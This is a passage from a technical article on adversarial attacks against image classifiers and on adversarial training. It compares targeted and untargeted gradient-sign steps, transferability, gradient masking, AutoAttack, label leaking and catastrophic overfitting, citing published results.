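The difference between the two versions is easiest to see in a linear model with logits z_k = w_k · x + b_k. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is p − e_y, as before. Multiplying by the weights gives

∇ₓJ(x, y) = Σ_k p_k w_k − w_y

The sum is the average of the class weight vectors w_k, weighted by class probability. An untargeted step takes the signs of this average minus the true class's vector. A targeted step takes the signs of the target class's vector minus the average. The same formula holds for a deep network at any one image if w_k is the input gradient of logit k at that image.

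With two classes, p₁ + p₂ = 1 and the gradients simplify to

∇ₓJ(x, 1) = p₂(w₂ − w₁)

∇ₓJ(x, 2) = −p₁(w₂ − w₁)

With two classes, the input gradients of the cross-entropy loss for the true class and for the target class point in opposite directions. The untargeted step adds the sign of the first gradient and the targeted step subtracts the sign of the second, so the two steps are the same. With three or more classes, the gradients also depend on the other classes, and the steps can differ.

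Suppose a model sorts inputs with three components into three classes, with weight vectors w_A = (1, −1, 0), w_B = (−1, 1, 0) and w_C = (0, −1, 2). For an input whose true class is A, the model assigns probabilities of 0.70 to A, 0.25 to B and 0.05 to C. The average of the weight vectors, weighted by these probabilities, is (0.45, −0.50, 0.10).

| | Untargeted | Targeted at C |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−0.55, 0.50, 0.10) | (0.45, 0.50, −1.90) |
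| Signs of the step | (−, +, +) | (−, −, +) |
| Change in the score of A | −2ε | 0 |
| Change in the score of B | +2ε | 0 |
| Change in the score of C | +ε | +3ε |
| New prediction | B, from ε ≈ 0.26 | C, from ε ≈ 0.88 |

At the start, A leads B by log(0.70/0.25) = 1.03. The untargeted step narrows that gap by 4ε, so B equals A at ε ≈ 0.26. A leads C by log(0.70/0.05) = 2.64, and the targeted step narrows that gap by 3ε, so C equals A at ε ≈ 0.88. At ε = 0.3, the untargeted step has changed the prediction from A to B, with B at 50% and A at 42%, while the targeted step has only raised C from 5% to 11%.

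A and C have the same weight on the second component, so changing it does not affect the gap between their scores. The untargeted step raises it to increase B's score relative to A's, while the targeted step lowers it to reduce B's score relative to C's.

Reaching C takes a larger ε because of the model, not because a single step is crude. Under a max-norm budget of ε, no perturbation can close the gap between A and another class k by more than ε‖w_k − w_A‖₁. This limit is 4ε for B and 3ε for C, and the steps in the table reach it in both cases.

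A step targeted at B has signs (−, +, −). It reaches B at the same ε as the untargeted step but lowers C's score. The entropy step uses no label but has the same signs as the untargeted step, (−, +, +).

### Confidence and vanishing gradients

The untargeted gradient can also be written as

∇ₓJ(x, y) = (1 − p_y)(m − w_y)

where m is the weighted average over the other classes alone. A confident network makes the factor 1 − p_y tiny, but taking signs removes it.

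High confidence may mean that the attacker needs a larger step. If A's probability rises to 99.9999% while B and C keep their 5 : 1 ratio and the weights stay the same, A's lead over B grows to 14.0 and the required ε to 3.5. But if the model is confident only because all its weights and biases are ten times as large, A's lead and the rate at which it shrinks as ε increases both grow tenfold. An ε of about 0.26 is then still enough, even though A's probability is 99.997%.

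Rounding interferes with the untargeted step when the network is very confident in the correct class. Networks commonly compute with 32-bit numbers, which carry about seven significant digits. Once the correct class's logit leads by more than about 17, the computer stores its probability as exactly 1. The term that would lower its score then disappears from the gradient, and the step only raises the scores of the other classes. At a lead of around 100, the other classes' probabilities round to zero, and the step no longer changes the image.

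The targeted gradient doesn't have this problem. When the network is almost certain of the true class, the weighted average nearly equals w_true, so the gradient is close to w_true − w_target and keeps its full size. It shrinks only as the attack succeeds. An untargeted attacker can avoid the problem by increasing the largest wrong logit minus the correct one, an objective Carlini and Wagner introduced.

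Small gradients are therefore a weak explanation when a sign-based attack fails. In *FDA*, Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019) attributed the lower success of several iterative attacks on very deep networks to vanishing gradients. Their untargeted cross-entropy attack changed 99.9% of predictions on VGG-16 but only 92.6% on the much deeper PNASNet. Yet the success rate of the attack on the logits, where softmax can't shrink the gradient, fell about as much, from 99.9% to 92.4%.

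### Why untargeted errors often fall on similar classes

Another way to write the untargeted gradient shows how much each wrong class contributes:

∇ₓJ(x, y) = Σ_{k≠y} p_k(w_k − w_y)

Each wrong class pulls the image towards itself in proportion to its current probability, so in the three-class example B's pull has five times the weight of C's. B's probability also starts closer to A's, so a smaller change is enough for B to overtake A. For a photograph of a sled dog, the most likely wrong classes are usually other breeds of sled dog. Kurakin and colleagues called mistakes between such similar classes "uninteresting" and introduced the least-likely-class attack to avoid them.

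The formula doesn't guarantee this outcome, because similar classes may also have similar weights. If w_B in the example were (0.8, −0.8, 0) and the probabilities stayed the same, the untargeted step would close the gap between A and B by only 0.4ε. Reaching B would take ε ≈ 2.6, so the step would reach C first, at ε = 0.88.

On ImageNet, however, an adversarial example that fools another network is usually assigned to a class similar to the correct one. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) took 19,025 images that seven networks all classified correctly. They used two many-step attacks to push each image towards a selected class on one network, then checked how the other networks classified it. Of the examples that fooled another network, 71% were assigned to one of the top five classes for the clean image. About 85% of those made from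 images of canines were classified as another canine, although only 13% of the possible wrong classes are canine. For cats and their relatives, the figure was 51%, against about 1% by chance. The attacks evidently moved other networks away from the correct class more reliably than they moved them to the selected one.

Ozbulak and colleagues question whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count as much as misreading a road sign. Both mistakes raise the error rate equally.

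Ganeshan and colleagues measured how far an attack changed a network's prediction by ranking all the classes before and after it. On Inception v3, repeated untargeted steps produced a new label that had ranked 62nd on average before the attack, and pushed the old label down to 525th. Steps towards the least likely class produced a new label that had ranked 599th on average, but pushed the old label down only to 92nd. The targeted attack changed the prediction more drastically but left more evidence of the original class in the network's output.

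The average rank of 599 also shows that many of these attacks missed their target. The target was the least likely of 1,000 classes, which has rank 1,000, so at most about 60% of the misclassified images can have been assigned to it.

### Success on the attacked network

In 2016, the least-likely-class attack looked much stronger than the untargeted one. Kurakin and colleagues reported these error rates in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* for an ordinarily trained Inception v3 network:

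| | One step | Repeated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the true class | 63–69% | 74.1% |
| Towards the least likely class | 70.5% | 99.3% |

The range in the first cell covers budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, and the other figures are for ε = 16. In all four cells, any wrong answer counts as a success, including those on the roughly 22% of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. For a single step, the choice of label made little difference. Only repeated steps toward a distant target made the network misclassify almost every image.

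The 74.1% for repeated untargeted steps is suspiciously low. The correct class stayed in first place on 25.9% of the images and in the top five on 28.8%. So the attack usually either pushed the correct class out of the top five or left it in first place, as if it had no usable gradient on about a quarter of the images. Three years later, Ganeshan and colleagues found the opposite order on the same architecture, using five steps and a budget of only 4: the untargeted attack changed 99.2% of predictions and the least-likely-class attack 89.1%. The 2016 figures are therefore poor evidence that aiming at a class makes an attack stronger.

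In current measurements, targeted attacks need larger perturbations than untargeted ones. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, searched for the smallest successful perturbations on three image collections at four resolutions. They compared the mean squared change per pixel value at which 90% of attacks succeeded. Forcing a particular class took 2.2 to 3.9 times the untargeted figure on average, and up to 6.5 times for the hardest target. In Euclidean length, the targeted perturbations were 1.5 to 2 times as large on average and about 2.5 times at most.

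They also proved that this relative difference disappears as the number of pixels grows, provided that every class occupies at least a fixed share of the space of possible images and that its images are spread widely enough through that space. Their data violate the second condition, because real image classes occupy a tiny part of the space. The measured ratio still fell with resolution for photographs of food and vegetable seeds. For AI-generated images, it fell at first, then rose to slightly above its starting value.

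### Transfer to other networks

The order of the 2016 attacks reversed when Kurakin and colleagues tried the examples on networks other than the one they had attacked. They used four Inception networks, 1,000 images and a budget of 16. The transfer rate is the share of examples that fooled the source network and also fooled another one:

| Attack | Transfer rate | Average | Error on another network, all examples | Average |
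|---|---|---|---|---|
| One untargeted step | 47–59% | 54% | 45–55% | 51% |
| Repeated untargeted steps | 30–46% | 39% | 40–51% | 46% |
| Repeated steps to the least likely class | 9–15% | 12% | 27–35% | 31% |

Repeating the step lowered the average transfer rate by 15 points, and adding a distant target lowered it by another 27. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that repeated attacks overfit to the parameters of the source network. Later work explains transfer by similarities in how networks arrange features that share dimensions.

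Part of the single step's lead arises because the transfer rate counts only images that fool the source network. A single step fools the source on only about two-thirds of images, presumably the more fragile ones, which other networks are also likely to get wrong. When all images are counted, its lead over repeated untargeted steps shrinks from 15 points to 5. The least-likely-class attack remains far behind, raising the other networks' error rate only about 9 points above its level on clean images.

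The single step still transfers better than plain repeated steps in a current benchmark. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255 and tested the examples on seven other networks and five defences. Averaged over those twelve targets, the single step succeeded 28.7% of the time and ten plain steps 21.7%. On the ResNet-50 itself, the single step succeeded 49.2% of the time and the ten steps 99.6%.

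Small changes to the repeated attack reverse this order. Ten steps with momentum, which adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to each new one, succeeded 33.1% of the time on the same twelve. The best gradient-based method reached 75.7% by searching for regions where the loss stays high all around the example. So repetition itself doesn't prevent transfer, and the single step is no longer a strong choice for attacking an unknown image classifier.

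Results in other settings vary. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), a study of malware detectors, made examples on a neural network and tested them on a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The single step reached a success rate of 52.9% at best and PGD 45.2%. But PGD's perturbations were 21% smaller on average, which may account for some of the difference.

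*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) found that repeated attacks transferred better than the single step on two datasets of small photographs. The study made its examples on a substitute model trained for the attack. Fitting an example tightly to the substitute probably reduces transfer less if the substitute closely imitates the target.

Making an unknown network predict a chosen class is much harder than causing any error. Wang and colleagues gave the targeted attacks 300 steps instead of 10. One of them succeeded on every image on the ResNet-50, but on only 1% to 14% of images on the seven other undefended networks. The best method, which computes gradients on transformed copies of the image, succeeded on 42% to 94% of images on those seven. Against an adversarially trained network, every targeted attack but one succeeded on at most 0.3% of images.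 The exception, which randomly varies both the image transformations and the perturbation, succeeded on 45%.

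## Training on freshly generated examples

Adversarial training perturbs the training images using the network's current weights, then trains the network on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The gradient-sign step made this fast enough to do for every batch. Networks trained this way soon resisted the step itself, but until 2020 they rarely resisted stronger attacks.

### The objective and one training step

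Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues wrote the adversarial version as two nested problems:

min_θ E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum taken over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

E stands for the average over the data. The attacker's inner problem is to find the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to choose weights that keep these worst-case losses low. If the inner maximum for an image is below 0.69, the threshold derived earlier, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so every training method uses an attack in place of the exact calculation. FGSM solves the inner problem for a linear approximation of the loss, and PGD searches for the maximum in many steps.

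On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues carried out each training step as follows:

1. Take a batch of 32 labelled images.
2. Compute the input gradients of 16 of them at the current weights and build their perturbed counterparts.
3. Replace those 16 images with their counterparts, keep the true labels, and leave the other 16 images clean.
4. Compute the loss on the mixed batch and update the weights once.
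5. Repeat with the next batch and the new weights.

Their loss gave a perturbed image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one, so the perturbed half of the batch supplied 23% of the total weight. They recommended mixing both kinds in every batch because the network used batch normalisation, which rescales activations by the mean and spread of the current batch. Goodfellow and colleagues had instead counted both versions of each image equally:

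½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

Mądry and colleagues dropped the clean term and trained on perturbed images alone.

The weight update treats the perturbation δ as a constant. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the sign function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient does not account for how the attack will change when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, supports this shortcut if δ is the maximiser, because under smoothness conditions the gradient computed with δ held fixed then gives a direction that lowers the inner maximum. The theorem does not cover a δ that falls short of the maximum, and an update can then lower the training loss by weakening the attack instead of making the network more robust.

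Adversarial examples become outdated during training because they depend on the model's weights. In a linear two-class model, the gradient-sign step moves each pixel according to the sign of its weight. If an update flips that sign, the old change to the pixel moves the output toward the correct class. A network trained on a fixed set of perturbed images could also learn those particular images and remain vulnerable to other perturbations within the same per-pixel limit.

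Making an adversarial example with one gradient step takes a forward and a backward pass, and the weight update takes another of each. Perturbing every image therefore makes an epoch (one pass through the training data) take about as much computation as two ordinary epochs, or as eight with a seven-step attack.

### The exact worst case for logistic regression

For logistic regression, the inner problem has an exact solution. With labels y = ±1 and margin m = y(w·x + b), the loss is log(1 + exp(−m)) and the gradient-sign step is δ = −εy · sign(w). This changes the margin by y(w·δ) = −ε‖w‖₁, which, as noted earlier, is the largest drop that any perturbation in the box can cause. The loss rises whenever the margin falls, so the worst-case loss, ignoring the limits on pixel values, is

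log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

This resembles ordinary training with an L1 penalty, log(1 + exp(−m)) + λ‖w‖₁, which also discourages large weights. The difference is that the adversarial term sits inside the exponential. With the margin held fixed, the derivative of each loss with respect to ‖w‖₁ is

adversarial training: ε · σ(ε‖w‖₁ − m), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

L1 penalty: λ

The factor σ(ε‖w‖₁ − m) is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong class after the attack. If ε‖w‖₁ is 2, the pressure to shrink the weights is 0.88ε for a point on the boundary (m = 0), 0.5ε at m = 2 and only 0.0003ε at m = 10. The pressure is therefore weak on points that the model classifies confidently even under attack, while the pressure from an L1 penalty does not depend on the margin. Doubling w and b doubles the L1 penalty but lowers the adversarial loss on every point whose margin exceeds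 ε‖w‖₁.

Adversarial training makes an underfitting model fit its data even worse, because the pressure to shrink the weights stays near full strength on misclassified points. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that an L1 penalty overestimates the damage a perturbation can do even more when a model has several classes or layers, because a single perturbation usually cannot align with the weights of every class at once. Their MNIST networks trained well on perturbations of ε = 0.25, but an L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, a hundred times smaller, left more than 5% of the training digits misclassified. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but did not improve its test error.

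### The 2014 results on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues first applied the method to a maxout network that already used dropout. Its error on clean test digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, which is ten fewer mistakes in 10,000 and could be chance. The network still misclassified some perturbed training digits, so they enlarged it from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and chose when to stop training by its error on perturbed validation digits. Four of five runs ended with a test error of 0.77% and one with 0.83%, an average of 0.782%. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted and had an error of 1.14%. The difference of about 36 mistakes in 10,000 is more convincing than the first gain, although the 0.782% average was statistically indistinguishable from the best earlier result of 0.79%.

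Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the trained network's average confidence on the ones it misclassified was still 81.4%.

Two control experiments tested whether any perturbation of the same size would have worked as well. In one, each training pixel moved up or down by ε at random. In the other, each pixel received noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The resulting networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, about as many as the undefended network. The effects of random changes mostly cancel, so most noisy images are barely harder to classify than clean ones, and some are easier.

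They also tried perturbing hidden activations instead of pixels. Networks with unbounded hidden units learned very large activations, so a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. The training loss fell, but the networks had not become more robust.

### The 2016 results on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues scaled the method up to Inception v3 and ImageNet, using single steps towards the least likely class. They drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for each training image, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that value. The table gives accuracy on the validation images after about 140,000 to 150,000 training steps:

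| Test attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One step | Adversarial | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Repeated steps | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Repeated steps | Adversarial | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training raised accuracy against the single-step attack at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to the 77.6% on clean images. Repeating the same kind of step brought the accuracy down to 1.5%. Training on these repeated-step attacks took more computation and lowered clean accuracy without making the network robust. Kurakin and colleagues suspected that robustness required much larger networks.

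Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points on ImageNet, whereas it had improved on MNIST. The proposed explanation was that adversarial training works as a regulariser, which helps a network that overfits a small dataset. ImageNet networks still make many errors on their training data, and a regulariser adds to those errors.

They also compared nine ways of perturbing the training images with no perturbation at all, after 90,000 training steps:

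| Training perturbation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under one step, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 36.7% |
| Away from the true class (FGSM) | 74.9% | 83.2% |
| Away from the predicted class | 76.4% | 40.0% |
| Towards higher entropy | 76.4% | 54.8% |
| Towards a random class | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| Towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.2% |
| Gradient scaled by Euclidean length | 76.8% | 22.5%* |
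| Gradient scaled by largest entry | 75.6% | 25.0%* |
| Random signs | 76.5% | 32.7% |
| Random normal noise | 76.6% | 31.8% |

The test attack was FGSM except in the two rows with asterisks, which used a step towards the least likely class and so are not directly comparable with the others. The 83.2% for FGSM is higher than the same network's clean accuracy because of label leaking, which is described in the next section. Setting that result aside, the best training targets were the random and least likely classes. Again, neither kind of random noise helped.

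Kurakin and colleagues were somewhat reassured that multi-step attacks transfer poorly between networks. An attacker without access to the weights would have to rely on single-step examples made on another network, and the network they had trained seemed to resist these.

### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that a network can have a low loss on single-step examples without being robust. The loss may be low because there are no high-loss points in the box of allowed perturbations around each image. But it may also be low because the loss curves so sharply near each image that the gradient there doesn't point to the high-loss points in the box, which is called gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues compared gradient masking to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer didn't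 intend.

Their measurements showed that the 2016 network had ended up in the second condition. One step towards the least likely class produced 19% as much loss as a repeated attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% as much on the adversarially trained network. The average cosine similarity between the single-step and repeated perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not simply become flat.

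They then built an attack to get past the masking. It moves every pixel by ε/2 in a random direction, computes the gradient at the new point and takes a sign step of ε/2 from there. Their error rates, at a budget of 16/256, include images that the networks misclassify without any attack:

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step from the image | 69.6% | 26.6% |
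| Random half-step, then gradient half-step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One step computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

Against the adversarially trained network, starting with a random half-step did more damage than starting with a gradient step, so the gradient at the image was less useful than a random direction. Examples made on a different network also did more damage than single-step examples made on the network itself. The order should be reversed for a robust network, as it is for the ordinary one. Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 results showed a faint sign of the same problem. Their adversarially trained MNIST network misclassified 17.9% of the examples made on it, but 19.6% of those made on the original network.

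As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some training examples from other networks. It picks the source for each batch at random from the current network and several fixed, pre-trained ones. Training can't weaken the examples that come from the fixed networks. Compared with single-step adversarial training, the method cut Inception v3's error rate against the worst of a set of transferred attacks from 40.8% to 34.0%, but raised its clean error from 22.0% to 23.6%. For a larger network, Inception-ResNet v2, the error rate under attack fell from 34.5% to 27.0%. That network came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 defence competition, in which all attacks were transferred. But these networks were no better than the 2016 network against an attacker who had their weights and used repeated steps or a random start.

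Adding the random half-step to training didn't solve the problem either. An MNIST network trained that way had more than 90% accuracy under the attack used in training but 18.0% under a twenty-step PGD attack.

### Random starts in 2020

Three years later, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made single-step training work with a different random start. For each image they

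1. draw every component of δ uniformly between −ε and ε,
2. compute the gradient at x + δ and add α times its sign to δ,
3. clip δ back to the budget and update the weights on x + δ.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 PGD steps from each of ten random starts:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
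| One step of 8/255 from the image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 min |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 min |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 min |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 min |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 min |

The two zeros are cases of catastrophic overfitting, in which resistance to multi-step attacks collapses during training. Wong and colleagues suggested that single-step training fails when its examples cover too little of the box. A step of ε from the original image changes every component by ±ε, and a step of 2ε from a random start ends on the edge of the box after clipping. The earlier half-step method changes each component by 0 or ±ε, because its two halves either cancel or add up. A uniform start with a shorter step also produces the values in between.

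An exact solver was used on small MNIST networks to check that the new single-step method didn't merely mask gradients. At ε = 0.1, the solver proved that 96.8% of test digits were safe from every allowed perturbation after single-step training, and 96.7% after PGD training. It was too slow for ε = 0.3 or for larger datasets.

The paper describes single-step training as being as effective as PGD training, but its table shows single-step training 4.6 points behind on CIFAR-10. The claim holds only in comparison with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD training in 2017. Most of the speed-up, from 80 hours to 6 minutes, comes from a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. With the same improvements, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes and single-step training in 6.3, so the single step itself made training nearly three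 times as fast.

### More noise and no clipping

The random start stopped working when training used larger perturbations. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) measured 46.1% robust accuracy after training with it at 8/255, but zero after training at 12/255. They tested at 8/255 in both cases.

They blamed the clipping. If the noise has already moved a pixel up by 0.9ε and the gradient step would add another ε, clipping leaves only 0.1ε of the step. With noise drawn uniformly from the box and a step of ε, clipping removes a quarter of the step on average, and it would remove half if the noise range were twice as wide.

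N-FGSM treats the noise as ordinary data augmentation, like cropping or flipping an image. It draws noise between −2ε and 2ε, takes a full sign step of ε from the noisy image and doesn't clip the result back to the budget, so a training pixel can move by up to 3ε. Training with longer steps and no noise still collapsed, so larger perturbations alone don't explain the method's success. The noise has to grow with the step, because with noise up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.7% robust accuracy but a step of 1.5ε gave zero.

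N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign, a method that penalises differences between nearby input gradients, with a third of the computation. On ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 6/255, it had 17.1% robust accuracy, compared with 16.5% for the clipped random start and 0.1% for plain FGSM training. Ten-step PGD training still produced more robust models, and de Jorge and colleagues found that the gap widened as the budget grew.

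### A stronger test: AutoAttack

Masked gradients can cause both FGSM and PGD to miss adversarial examples, so comparisons between training methods need a test that doesn't depend on one attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the logits were so large that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD far more effective.

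Their test suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD, which halves its step when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far, using the cross-entropy loss.
- A targeted APGD aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, with a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled.
- A targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction.
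- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 random changes and uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't stop it.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. The untargeted form of the rescaling-proof loss shows how it works:

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies both the numerator and denominator by ten, so the loss stays the same.

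Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack. All but two had lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points.

### Cost and robust accuracy in 2026

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) used more than twenty methods to train networks of the same size for 100 epochs without extra data. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255, averaged over three runs, for some of these methods. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs and Tiny-ImageNet has 200.

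| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 min |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 32 min |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 min |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 min |

LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed images. LIET comes within half a point of PGD training on all three datasets and takes 37% as long on CIFAR-10. NuAT does equally well on CIFAR-10 but fails on the harder datasets. Plain FGSM training scores 37% instead of zero, probably because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint from each run that did best on a small validation set, which can select a version saved before the collapse.

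Two comparisons in the benchmark make the single-step methods look stronger than they are. The first is with PGD training without weight averaging, which scores only 44.3% on CIFAR-10, well below LIET. Pan and Yao say they used averaging for the other methods, so PGD training with averaging is the fairer comparison. The second uses a 50-step PGD attack, under which LIET leads the averaged PGD network by 56.0% to 54.2%, but it is half a point behind under AutoAttack.

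Not every single-step method is cheap, either. GradAlign took 26% longer than PGD training on Tiny-ImageNet and was less robust.

Pan later closed most of the remaining gap with a method that resets the weights to their running average when validation robustness drops sharply. The method matched averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10, at 50.45%, and scored higher on CIFAR-100 (27.2% to 26.9%) and Tiny-ImageNet (20.5% to 19.8%). A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD training and 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest earlier single-step methods. These results come from only three or four runs per dataset, and half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets.

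Such timings leave out the trial runs needed to choose a method's settings, and Pan tuned the strength of two loss terms separately for each dataset. Teymourian and colleagues argue that such tuning defeats the purpose of fast training, and they use one set of values throughout. Their method also computes a second input gradient with little extra computation, by extending the backward pass of the weight update one layer further, to the pixels.

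The near-tie with PGD training applies to a budget of 8/255. Neither Pan nor Pan and Yao tested the larger budgets at which de Jorge and colleagues had found that multi-step training did better.

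## Failures of single-step training: label leaking and catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training lowers a network's loss on images perturbed by a single procedure. The network can reach a low loss by resisting small changes in general, or by learning the regularities of that procedure. In label leaking, the perturbation reveals the correct class. In catastrophic overfitting, robustness to multi-step attacks collapses within a fraction of an epoch, while accuracy under the training attack stays high or rises.

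### When an attack raises accuracy

Kurakin and colleagues discovered label leaking when an attack improved their network's accuracy. They trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with two kinds of single step and tested each network with the kind it had trained on:

| Training and test attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from the true class (FGSM) | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
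| Towards the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM-trained network misclassified 23.4% of clean images but only 11.3% of images attacked at ε = 8. FGSM uses the true label to set the direction of every pixel change, so the pattern of changes depends on the label. Kurakin and colleagues believe that a single step is simple and predictable enough for a network to recognise that pattern.

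A linear model can't exploit the pattern because the step always lowers its margin, but a deep network can if its loss first rises and then falls along the attack direction. The step follows the initial rise but ends where the loss is lower than at the clean image. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) offers some evidence for this, reporting a slightly negative correlation between the gradients at the clean and perturbed images over a range of small perturbation budgets.

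Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image perturbed using the true label but misclassifies the same image perturbed without it. By this test, the 2014 MNIST network also leaked labels, with a maximum of 79 out of 10,000 at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leak corrected.

Building the perturbation without the true label prevents label leaking. Testing can use the predicted label instead, and training can use the least likely class or a random one. A network that learned to recover its predicted label from the perturbation would only reproduce its original prediction. Applying the step repeatedly also removed label leaking, presumably because the resulting perturbation is harder to predict.

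Leaving out the true label may not always prevent label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning* describes label leaking even in examples made without the true label. The model's predicted label is usually the true one, so an attack that uses the predicted label takes the same step on most images as one that uses the true label.

### A collapse within 100 batches

Catastrophic overfitting can produce the same reversal, but it also destroys robustness that the network had already gained. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%.

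Pan trained the same kind of network with the same budget and saved the weights every 100 batches. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. The two checkpoints compared in the first section lie on either side of it in one run, and the direction of the single step changed between them as well:

| | Last healthy checkpoint | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
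| Accuracy under ten PGD steps | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the single-step and ten-step directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of zero means the single step is at right angles to the direction the stronger attack finds. The training attack is then weak, so the network is effectively training on clean images again. This would explain why clean accuracy rises as robustness disappears.

Checkpoints at shorter intervals showed that the drop in robust accuracy took about 75 batches. The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the drop, which gave some warning. Teymourian and colleagues found a similar signal in the cosine between the gradient that builds the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image. In their example, this cosine, which takes almost no extra compute to monitor, began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM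 and PGD visibly separated.

A weak multi-step attack can miss the collapse. In an extreme case of gradient masking, Pan measured accuracy rising to 86% under an attack with three steps of 2/255.

Of the validation images that were robust at the start, 16% lost robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. In these images, the correct class led the next-highest class by a median of 1.02 logits, compared with 1.62 for the others. The images lost robustness in a similar order in an independently trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

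### Following the weights from robust to collapsed

With each set of weights w, Pan also saved a running average w̄, which training updates after every batch:

w̄ ← 0.9995 w̄ + 0.0005 w

A network using the averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout the event. This is partly a delay, since the weights from the latest 100 batches make up only about 5% of the average. But the averaged network often went much longer without collapsing. Pan checked 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from an earlier benchmark. In four, the averaged network also collapsed, 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights did, and in the other seven it never collapsed during training. On CIFAR-100, it collapsed in all nine runs Pan could check.

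To find out whether the training loss opposes the collapse, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones:

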